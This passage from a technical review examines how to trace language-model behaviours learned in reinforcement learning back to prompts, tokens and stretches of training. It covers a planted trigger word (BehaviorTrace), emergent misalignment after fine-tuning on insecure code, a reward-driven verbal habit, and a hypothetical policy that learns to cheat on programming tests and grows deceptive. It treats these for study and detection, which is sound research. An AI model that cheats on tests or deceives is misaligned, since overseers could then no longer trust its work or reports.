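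Reusing responses also permanently excludes some prompts. If all of a prompt's stored responses are correct or all are wrong, their advantages are zero at every checkpoint. The paper filters out these prompts, which left about 19,000 of the 47,000 to score for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. CROPI can therefore never select problems that the initial policy always failed, even if the trained policy has begun to solve them.

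The selected prompts also show that a 50% pass rate doesn't reliably indicate the highest value. On the 100 highest-scoring prompts for one benchmark, the current policy's average pass rate rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.87 later in training. The initial policy's pass rate on the selected prompts fell from 0.75 to about 0.53, so the method selected harder problems as the policy improved, but still ones that the current policy could usually solve.

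### Training on a single prompt

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took prompt selection to its extreme in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Training on a single mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and training on about 1,200 problems did no better. The team ranked candidate problems by how much their rewards had varied in an earlier training run, but many other single problems also produced gains of around 30 points.

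If many prompts can each produce most of the improvement, the value of a prompt depends on which others are present. Suppose training on any one of 1,000 prompts raises accuracy by 30 points, and adding the rest gains nothing more. Each prompt is then worth 30 points on its own, but its leave-one-out effect in the full set is zero and its Shapley value is 0.03 points. All three values are correct, but the success of a one-prompt run is no evidence that the prompt mattered in a normal run, where the others were also present.

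Later work makes it doubtful that the problem itself taught the model much. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH500 score rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help other model families. This suggests that training on almost anything can bring out abilities these Qwen models already have.

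LearnAlign's experiments fit this explanation. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 55.7% to 73.1%, which is more than 80% of the gain from the full training set. Choosing the 100 problems by score added only 1.7 points. Most of the LIMR, LearnAlign and CROPI experiments also used Qwen2.5 models and mathematics problems, so a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that prompt selection helped.

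### Predicted values and actual retraining

The main experiments in the four papers don't compare predicted prompt values with the results of training without those prompts. As with the episode filters, better training results don't show that the individual scores are accurate. Liu and colleagues did compare predictions with retraining, but for single records in control tasks.

The missing test is feasible at small scale. In LearnAlign's experiments, training the 3B model on 1,000 prompts took 2.4 hours on one GPU. Training on 100 random subsets of that size, four times each, would take 960 GPU-hours, about as much as 23 full-data runs. The LDS could then measure whether subsets with higher total scores produce better models. Random subsets may differ too little for this to work. If so, researchers could draw each subset mainly from high-scoring or low-scoring prompts. Even a single run on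 the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts would be informative, since the resulting model should do clearly worse than one trained on a random set.

Such a test would also have to account for noise in the scores. Yang and colleagues scored the same prompts twice at the same checkpoint, sampling new responses each time. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per prompt, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Most of their selection experiments used only 16. They argue that a moderate correlation is enough for choosing a useful set of prompts, and their results support this, but a score that varies this much between samples can't be a precise estimate of one prompt's value.

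### Whether scores carry over

Influence scores computed at one checkpoint are somewhat less useful at the next. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, selecting prompts by influence once gave 68.7%, while repeating the selection during training gave 70.3%. Both used 10% of the prompts at a time, but repeating the selection exposes the policy to more different prompts overall. This wider exposure doesn't explain the gain, because repeated random selection reached only 68.0%.

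Old responses make the problem worse even when the gradients come from the current policy. The CROPI paper compared gradients from stored and new responses for 50 prompts after 200 training steps. The two gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.6 for 40 of the prompts, but the prompt rankings agreed much less. When each prompt's gradient served in turn as the reference, the two rankings shared only 29% of their top tenth on average, compared with about 10% by chance. Some of this disagreement probably comes from sampling noise rather than the age of the responses, and comparing gradients from two sets of new responses would show how much.

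There is even less evidence on whether scores transfer between models. Pass rates depend on the model, so a prompt that is too hard for a small model may be ideal for a larger one. LIMR's mixed results on the 3B and 7B models show that a selection method can work on one model and fail on another, but they don't test whether one model's scores are useful for the other. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* lists as an open question whether a small model's responses can be used to estimate a larger model's gradients. A direct test would score the prompts with each model, then train both models on both selections.

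## Credit to single tokens and positions

Developers can also look for influence at a much finer scale than the prompt, down to single tokens. Researchers use "credit" for two different things here. **Reward credit** is how much a token changed the expected reward of its own response. **Behavioural attribution** is how much the token's gradient changed a chosen behaviour of the trained policy.

Suppose a policy solves a problem 40% of the time, but 60% of the time once it has written "Suppose x is even". Those words have a reward credit of 0.2. Now suppose the policy opens half of its responses with "Sure" and half with "Okay", and is equally likely to succeed after either. "Sure" then has no reward credit. But if the only correct response in a GRPO group happens to open with "Sure", that token gets the same positive advantage as every other token in the response, and the update makes "Sure"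 more likely. Someone investigating why the model now opens with "Sure" so often would want to find this token despite its lack of reward credit.

PPO uses a critic to estimate reward credit at every token, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) argues that only positions where the next token was uncertain can hold much reward credit. A token the policy was almost certain to write would have appeared in successful and failed responses alike.

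### Splitting a response into token gradients

Let $\psi_t$ be the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. With one update per round and no KL penalty, a response $o$ contributes to the GRPO gradient in proportion to

$$g = \frac{\hat A}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\psi_t.$$

Up to a constant factor, the response's TracIn score is therefore the sum of its token scores, $\frac{\hat A}{|o|}\nabla f\cdot\psi_t$. Removing a token here means setting the weight of its gradient to zero but keeping it in the text, so later tokens still follow it. The analyst must still choose whether to replay later episodes or regenerate them.

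The cosine between a whole response and one of its tokens can be very small. Take a response of 200 tokens whose gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their sum has length $\sqrt{200}$, and its dot product with any one of them is 1. If only one token matters for the behaviour and the target points exactly along its gradient, the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.07.$$

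The cosine rises to 0.33 if the relevant token's gradient is five times as long as the others, or to 0.59 if instead ten of the 200 tokens have gradients that point in the same direction.

A small cosine is a problem because each of the other 199 tokens adds a little noise to the score. Suppose that an ordinary token's gradient has a random cosine with the target, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 200 tokens, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the relevant token has a cosine of 1 with the target, a response containing it scores higher than one without it in 84% of pairs. If its cosine is only 0.23, the figure drops to 59%, not much better than guessing.

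### The planted word in BehaviorTrace

The value of 0.23 comes from BehaviorTrace, the experiment that planted the word QZXBT in a small language model. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the word's own tokens with two targets. The in-context target is the gradient of the word where it occurs in the model's responses. The constructed target is its gradient when placed at the very start of a reply. These are the cosines, with 95% intervals:

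| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In context | 0.230 (0.211 to 0.248) | 0.114 (0.104 to 0.124) | 0.295 (0.257 to 0.334) |
| Constructed | −0.027 (−0.040 to −0.012) | 0.002 (−0.006 to 0.011) | −0.111 (−0.139 to −0.083) |

Before the experiment, Nautiyal required the in-context interval to lie entirely above 0.05 and the constructed interval entirely below it. All three seeds met this condition, whereas the scores for whole responses led to a different conclusion on each seed. An effect this small is sensitive to how much the gradients are compressed. Nautiyal notes that compressing them further, to 128 numbers each, would have added noise of about 0.09, nearly as much as the entire signal on seed 1.

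On seed 2, the constructed target pointed away from the real tokens, so attribution using it could have scored the tokens responsible for the behaviour as harmful to it.

Nautiyal describes the result as a lead, not a validated method. One reason is that the model uses the same embedding vector to read and write the planted token, which may make the token's gradient unusually easy to recognise. The shared vector can't fully explain the result, because the constructed target involves the same vector and didn't align. A more serious gap is that the reported cosines only compare two targets for one word. Locating the behaviour within a response would also require the word's tokens to align with the in-context target better than neighbouring tokens do.

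It is also unknown whether the signal is still detectable for behaviours that are spread across a response, such as sycophancy. The arithmetic above suggests that fifty slightly flattering tokens might be easier to detect in the whole-response gradient than one planted word if they all push the parameters in the same direction, but would be harder to detect if they push in unrelated directions.

Retraining could test token attribution directly. One run would give zero weight to the planted word's tokens in the boosted responses, and another would do the same to an equal number of random tokens. If the behaviour weakened only in the first run, the word's gradients were responsible. If it survived the first run, the model must have learned it from the surrounding text.

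### Unlikely tokens have large gradients

A language model turns a list of numbers, called logits, into token probabilities. If the policy samples a token that had probability $\pi$, the update pushes that token's logit by $\hat A(1-\pi)$ and each other token's logit by $-\hat A$ times that other token's probability. As in the two-action example, a nearly certain token gets almost no push, while one with a probability of 0.1 gets $0.9\hat A$.

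Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that the dependence on $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, carries over to the inner layers. If no layer stretches or shrinks signals without limit, the size of the gradient that one token sends to any layer lies between two multiples of $1-\pi$.

They then measured how a single update changed token probabilities in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, dividing the tokens into four groups by probability. Training only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the four groups in nearly the same pattern as training on all tokens, while training only on those above 0.75 gave a very different pattern. The likely tokens' probabilities even changed more when the update used only the unlikely tokens than when it used only the likely ones.

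A token's own gradient does not reliably explain its new probability. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely after the full update. The rest became less likely despite their positive advantage, presumably because other tokens' gradients also changed the shared parameters.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave a gradient 4.09 times as long as the full gradient, at an angle of 27.8° to it. Tokens with a probability above 0.8 gave a gradient half as long as the full gradient, at an angle of 42.9°. Gradients from different groups can partly cancel, so these lengths are not shares of a total. They also describe the update, not its effect on any particular behaviour.

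Yang and colleagues concluded that unlikely tokens have too much weight, and they tried two remedies. The first reduces the advantage of unlikely tokens, and the second updates on unlikely tokens before likely ones. They measured the remedies by reward gain. On the logic puzzles, the first remedy improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance over GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. On mathematics, the average over several benchmarks rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, and combining the remedies gave no further gain. The first remedy also needed a different setting for each kind of task.

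### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Another way to sort tokens is by entropy, which measures how undecided the policy was at a position:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v},$$

where $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy belongs to the position, whichever token the policy then picks. A policy that is 97% sure of one token has low entropy there, even if it happens to pick an unlikely alternative.

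Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, analysed over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Words like "however", "suppose" and "since" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy. They then trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and kept only the gradients of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives accuracy in percent:

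| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six-benchmark average, all tokens | Six-benchmark average, top 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

This is a removal experiment in which each run generates its own later responses. Removing the gradients of the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy raised the 32B model's AIME 2024 accuracy by 7.7 points, so those tokens as a class had an influence of −7.7 points. Training only on those tokens did much worse than normal training.

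Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their results support this for mathematics scores on Qwen models, but they find their Llama-3.1-8B run less convincing because its accuracy was so low. Averaging over 16 answers per question reduces random variation between answers, but not between training runs. Their main comparisons also lack a run trained on a random 20% of tokens, which would show how much of the gain comes simply from using fewer tokens.

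The result is measured only in reward gain, so it can't show which tokens are behind other behaviours. For example, once a model writes a planted word almost every time, the word's positions probably have low entropy, so a filter of this kind would discard them along with the formula fragments.

Yang and colleagues found that discarding likely tokens made GRPO much worse on their logic puzzles, whereas the entropy filter succeeded. The two filters keep different tokens, which may explain the apparent conflict. Where the policy was undecided, the entropy filter keeps whichever token it wrote, even if that was one of the likelier options. It also drops improbable tokens at positions where the policy was nearly certain. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the filter's success to favouring informative tokens from flatter distributions, which stay more stable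 during updates. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so this explanation still needs to be tested in a direct comparison.

*GMTS* (2026) instead selects tokens by the size of their gradient, which it finds rises roughly in line with entropy when both are on logarithmic scales. BehaviorTrace's results with gradient size are a reason not to treat such a ranking as attribution. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) criticizes most selection rules for relying on a single signal and leaving open how to combine the policy's uncertainty with the probability of the chosen token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) adds that even when some high-entropy tokens carry a useful signal, training can still fail, for instance because response lengths collapse.

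### Penalties on tokens that right and wrong answers share

Wrong responses often contain correct steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the question is how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong response lists the primes correctly, omits 29 in a later step and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list as heavily as the mistake, which can make right answers less likely too.

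Deng and colleagues measured this change one question at a time. They sampled eight responses, made a single GRPO update and recorded the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct responses, then reset the model for the next question. On some questions, the correct responses became only slightly more likely, or became less likely. Without the penalties on wrong responses, many of the increases in log-likelihood were several times as large.

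Their method, NTHR, scores each token $k'$ of a wrong response by its similarity to the tokens $k$ of all the correct ones:

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle.$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector just before it predicts a token, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the two prediction errors are. In the output layer, a token's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by $h$, so the score has the form of a TracIn dot product restricted to that layer. The target is the log-likelihood of the correct responses, and penalizing a token with a high score lowers that log-likelihood.

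Deng and colleagues tested the scores by removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens. This increased the gain of the correct responses on every question, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. Of the studies in this section, this comes closest to validating token attribution, because it compares predicted with measured effects on a stated behaviour and includes a random control. Each test covers only one update on one question, so it is a one-round removal with no effect on later data.

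The evidence for reward gain is weaker. NTHR raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points compared with GRPO. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, came from solving one more problem on AIME 2024 and five more on AMC, while scores fell on two of the three larger benchmarks. Behavioural change and reward gain can also move in opposite directions. Dropping all the penalties often raised the likelihood of correct responses the most, but it lowered the benchmark average of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.1% to 39.8%.

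*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use tools. In these models, wrong responses do the most damage when the model assigned them low probability and when they resemble correct ones.

### Where the trained model behaves differently

Some studies compare the trained model with the model before training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning substantially changes next-token probabilities at only a few positions. Replacing a small fraction of the original model's token choices with the trained model's recovered the performance gain, and the reverse replacement erased it. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared ways to find these positions. Choosing them by the signed difference between the two models' log-probabilities required fewer replacements than using entropy or measures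 that ignore the direction of change.

These experiments measure behavioural change and link it to reward, so they are useful for choosing a target function. They locate the positions where the new behaviour appears, but the training tokens that caused it may have been elsewhere. In Yang and colleagues' single-update test, the probabilities of likely tokens changed mainly because of gradients from unlikely tokens.

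### Records from late in an episode

In control tasks, one step of an episode corresponds to a token, and its position can bias a local score. Liu and colleagues removed single records in the LunarLander task and measured the effect over increasing numbers of rounds. One-round scores tended to overrate records from late in an episode, compared with the effects measured over more rounds. The share of late records that counted as harmful depended on the number of rounds measured.

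They don't explain the bias. It may arise because late states depend on all the earlier actions. As the policy changes, it may stop reaching the states where late records were useful, while records from the start of an episode remain relevant. Whatever the cause, a filter such as IIF, which uses one-round scores, would tend to keep records from late in an episode that do harm in later rounds.

The bias may not carry over to language models trained with GRPO, where early and late tokens share one advantage. A simple check would be to mask the first or last quarter of every response for one round, then measure the effect after one round and again after ten.

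## Finding when a behaviour appeared

Developers can use saved checkpoints to find the stretch of training in which a policy acquired a behaviour. This is less specific than identifying the token or episode that mattered, but a stretch can contain thousands of episodes, so its effect is easier to measure than a single episode's. Knowing the stretch also narrows down which rewards, prompts and logs a developer should inspect.

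The search has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour and a fixed set of test prompts.
2. Apply the measure to every checkpoint, including the one from before training.
3. Find the interval in which the measure changes.
4. Narrow the interval with checkpoints saved closer together.
5. Branch from a checkpoint before the change, training from there several times with and without the suspected data.

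If a behaviour only becomes more common during training, a binary search over 100 checkpoints finds when it appeared in about seven evaluations. Binary search can miss a behaviour that appears and then fades, which testing every checkpoint would show. In BehaviorTrace's seed 1, over 90% of responses contained the planted word at step 100, while the final policy produced it on 40% of the test prompts. The two figures come from different prompts, but they suggest that the behaviour weakened after the bonus ended.

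Narrowing the interval may require rerunning part of training to save more checkpoints. The rerun matches the original only if sampling and training are both reproducible, as in coupled retraining. Otherwise, the behaviour may appear at a different step in the rerun.

### What a small sample misses

If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent responses is

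$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of responses has only a 2% chance of appearing in 20 test responses. About 3,000 responses are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Finding no cases in 20 responses rules out only rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Nautiyal considered the planted behaviour to have emerged if the final checkpoint produced the word on at least three of the 20 test prompts (more than 10%). A policy with a true rate of 13% would pass about half the time. The rule is a reasonable check that the planting worked, but it would put the behaviour's onset too late.

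Suppose the odds of a behaviour grow tenfold every 100 steps, starting from 1 in 100,000:

| Step | True rate | Chance of a case in 20 responses | Log-probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.02% | −11.5 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.2% | −9.2 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 2% | −6.9 |
| 300 | 1% | 18% | −4.6 |
| 400 | 9% | 85% | −2.4 |
| 500 | 50% | Nearly 100% | −0.7 |

Someone who tests 20 responses at each checkpoint will probably not see the behaviour until step 300 or 400, and will then see its frequency rise suddenly. But the behaviour's log-probability rises steadily from the start, so there is no more reason to suspect the data from around step 400 than earlier data.

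The log-probability of a fixed piece of text can be computed exactly, without sampling, by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. But it covers only one wording, and the policy might express the same behaviour in others. The log-probability can also change because the policy's general style has changed. Subtracting the log-probability of a similar but neutral text reduces this problem. The text should be placed where the behaviour occurs in real responses, because BehaviorTrace's gradients differed so much between real and constructed contexts. Behaviours with many forms, such as flattery, still require sampling, but the log-probabilities of several typical examples can supplement it.

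### Occurrence, reinforcement and visibility

"When the behaviour appeared" can mean three different times:

- **First occurrence** is when a training response first contains the behaviour.
- **First reinforcement** is when an update on such a response first makes the behaviour more likely.
- **Visible onset** is when the chosen measure first exceeds its threshold.

These times can be far apart. If a behaviour has a rate of 0.1% and each training step samples 64 responses, it will occur about once every 16 steps, but a test with 20 responses is unlikely to detect it until it becomes much more common. An occurrence also may not reinforce the behaviour, for example if the response's advantage is zero or negative.

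Training logs are the best place to look for a behaviour's first occurrence, because a training run samples far more responses than most tests do. Searching them requires saving the text of the responses, but BehaviorTrace's logs kept only hashes.

The first occurrence may also predate reinforcement learning. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues examined the "aha moment", when a model in training seems to start rechecking its own work. They report that every model they tested outside the Llama 3 family already used phrases such as "recheck" and "try again" before any further training. Reinforcement learning could therefore make self-checking more common in these models, but it did not introduce the phrases. The paper's keyword list omits "wait" because the word does not always signal self-reflection, so a study that counted it could find a different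 onset in the same checkpoints.

In BehaviorTrace, a search that started with the first GRPO checkpoint would miss the supervised warm-up that created the association.

### How a driving habit formed

In the Highway task, Hu and colleagues tracked the probability of choosing "slower" when close behind another car. It rose steadily during training, but the most influential records changed in three phases:

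1. In the **association** phase, the top records showed either "slower" with a positive advantage or another action with a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
2. In the **clustering** phase, the top records still had this pattern but came mainly from similar situations, in which the car was following another.
3. In the **saturation** phase, most influence scores were close to zero and noise determined much of the ranking.

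They measured the change with a quantity called roughness. Let $x_i$ be the influence of record $i$ divided by the largest influence in the round, and let $k_{ij}$ be a weight that is larger when records $i$ and $j$ come from similar states. Roughness is the weighted average of the squared differences in influence:

$$\text{Roughness} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} k_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_{i<j} k_{ij}}.$$

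Roughness is low when similar records have similar influence. Suppose two records are similar, with a weight of 1 between them, and a third has a weight of 0.1 with each. If the similar records have influences of 1 and 0.9 and the third has 0.2, roughness is 0.10. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 raises roughness to 0.58.

The calculation used only records with positive influence and compared each with its nearest neighbours. Roughness was high during association, fell sharply during clustering and then stayed low with small fluctuations. Hu and colleagues found the same sequence in Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing up to a given height.

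The early rise in the probability of "slower" therefore came largely from a general preference for that action. Measuring the probability only behind other cars would show the rise, but not when the policy began to treat this situation differently. Measuring it on an empty road as well would distinguish the general preference from a specific response to other cars.

Roughness is weaker evidence than the top records that the way the policy learns has changed. The similarity weights come from the fully trained network's representation of each record. The current network becomes more like the fully trained one as training proceeds, so its gradients may fit the weights better for that reason alone. Dividing by the largest influence can also lower roughness if one extreme record leaves the others near zero. Taking the weights from a separately trained network and using a scaling less sensitive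 to extreme records would test both possibilities.

### Misalignment during supervised fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied when it appears during supervised fine-tuning, where the dataset is fixed. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to exclude changes that any training on code would cause.

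Every few steps, they scored 720 completions of neutral sentence openings for alignment and measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their copies on both random seeds. The table lists all seven runs with significant misalignment. Each run lasted about 40 steps:

| Model and seed | Last step without significant misalignment | Task learned by then |
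|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87% |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment in these runs came from continued training after the model had nearly mastered the task. The order of events supports this, but their method dates only when a difference becomes statistically significant. The difference can exist before then, and more completions might reveal it earlier. The onset also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe step was 24 on one seed and 12 on the other.

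The choice of measure can matter even more. On seed 200 of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, answers on a truthfulness test were getting worse around step 3, when the model had learned 6% of the task, but the alignment measure showed no significant change until after step 36. When the training data consisted of reckless medical advice, misalignment became visible after the model had learned, on average, 39% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the earlier onset to the overlap between medical advice and the alignment test's questions about harm.

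A behaviour can become visible between two checkpoints even if the examples used between them were not unusual. If training visits a fixed dataset in random order, each stretch contains much the same mixture of examples, and the behaviour may appear once many small changes add up to a detectable one. This explanation fits a test on GPT-4o, in which training on the same insecure code at 3% of the usual learning rate reduced misalignment by 76.5% and kept 97.7% of the task performance. In on-policy training, the mixture does change over time, but partly because the policy has already changed.

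Measurements inside the network might seem a better way to find the onset. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested one such signal, also in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. For each step $t$, they compared the small trainable module's parameters $v$ at neighbouring steps:

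$$\cos(v_{t+5}-v_t,\ v_{t-5}-v_t).$$

The value is −1 if the parameters move in a straight line and 1 if they reverse direction. Earlier work had reported a sharp turn when misalignment began. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200, but the rate of misaligned answers did not change at that point, and no such spike appeared in the later phases. An internal signal can help researchers decide where to save more checkpoints, but they still need to measure the behaviour itself.

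### Tracing a verbal habit to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of this kind in production reinforcement learning. OpenAI first clearly noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

A stronger rise with GPT-5.4 led OpenAI to the likely source. Responses using the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

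That explained the habit under the Nerdy prompt but not elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions with and without the prompt over the course of training, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other responses.

This explanation is plausible, since the reward comparison identifies a specific incentive and the parallel rise fits a habit that spreads. But another source could have raised both rates together. OpenAI also found many creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, which can include outputs from earlier models, so a later model can acquire the habit without receiving the Nerdy reward. The post reports no retraining without the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered the training data, so a decline in later models would not show how much each change had contributed.

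### From timing to cause

Timing can rule out some causes. A reward introduced after a behaviour began to increase cannot have started the increase, if the measure was sensitive enough to date it correctly. Timing rarely identifies the cause by itself, because many things change together during training. Suppose a policy learns to cheat on its programming tests and becomes more deceptive over the same 100 steps. Learning to cheat may have made it deceptive, the same updates may have favoured both behaviours, or longer training may have produced both for separate reasons.

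Branching can test the first explanation. Two sets of runs start from a checkpoint before either change. One continues training normally, and the other stops rewarding the cheating. If deception rises only in the normal runs, rewarding the cheating contributed to it. The altered policy generates its own later episodes, so this test is a re-simulation counterfactual for a whole stretch of training.

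Starting branches at several points can show when the reward mattered. Let $F(t)$ be the average final strength of the behaviour if the suspected reward stops at step $t$ and training otherwise continues to its normal end. The contribution of the stretch from step $s$ to step $t$ is

$$F(t)-F(s).$$

The contributions of successive stretches of training add up to the reward's total effect. For example, suppose that stopping the reward at steps 0, 50, 100 and 200 gives final strengths of the behaviour of 0.30, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. The reward between steps 50 and 100 then contributed 0.45 of the total 0.50, even if sampling first detected the behaviour at step 120. That stretch may not have been necessary, because the reward after step 100 might have taught the same behaviour without it. Branches that switch the reward off only between steps 50 and 100 would test this.

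The replacement data in a branch should also match the original data in length and amount. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, the model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of safe advice and then resisted further training on risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A control branch should alter an equal amount of unrelated data.

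Branches also need repeats, but far fewer than single episodes do. With a standard deviation of 0.3, estimated from Nautiyal's three final strengths, measuring the effect of a stretch with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 18 pairs of independent runs. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.3, while the single-episode effect of 0.01 considered earlier needed about 7,200 pairs. Branches from the same checkpoint probably vary less than complete runs, which would reduce the number of pairs, and coupled seeds could reduce it further if the branches are short.
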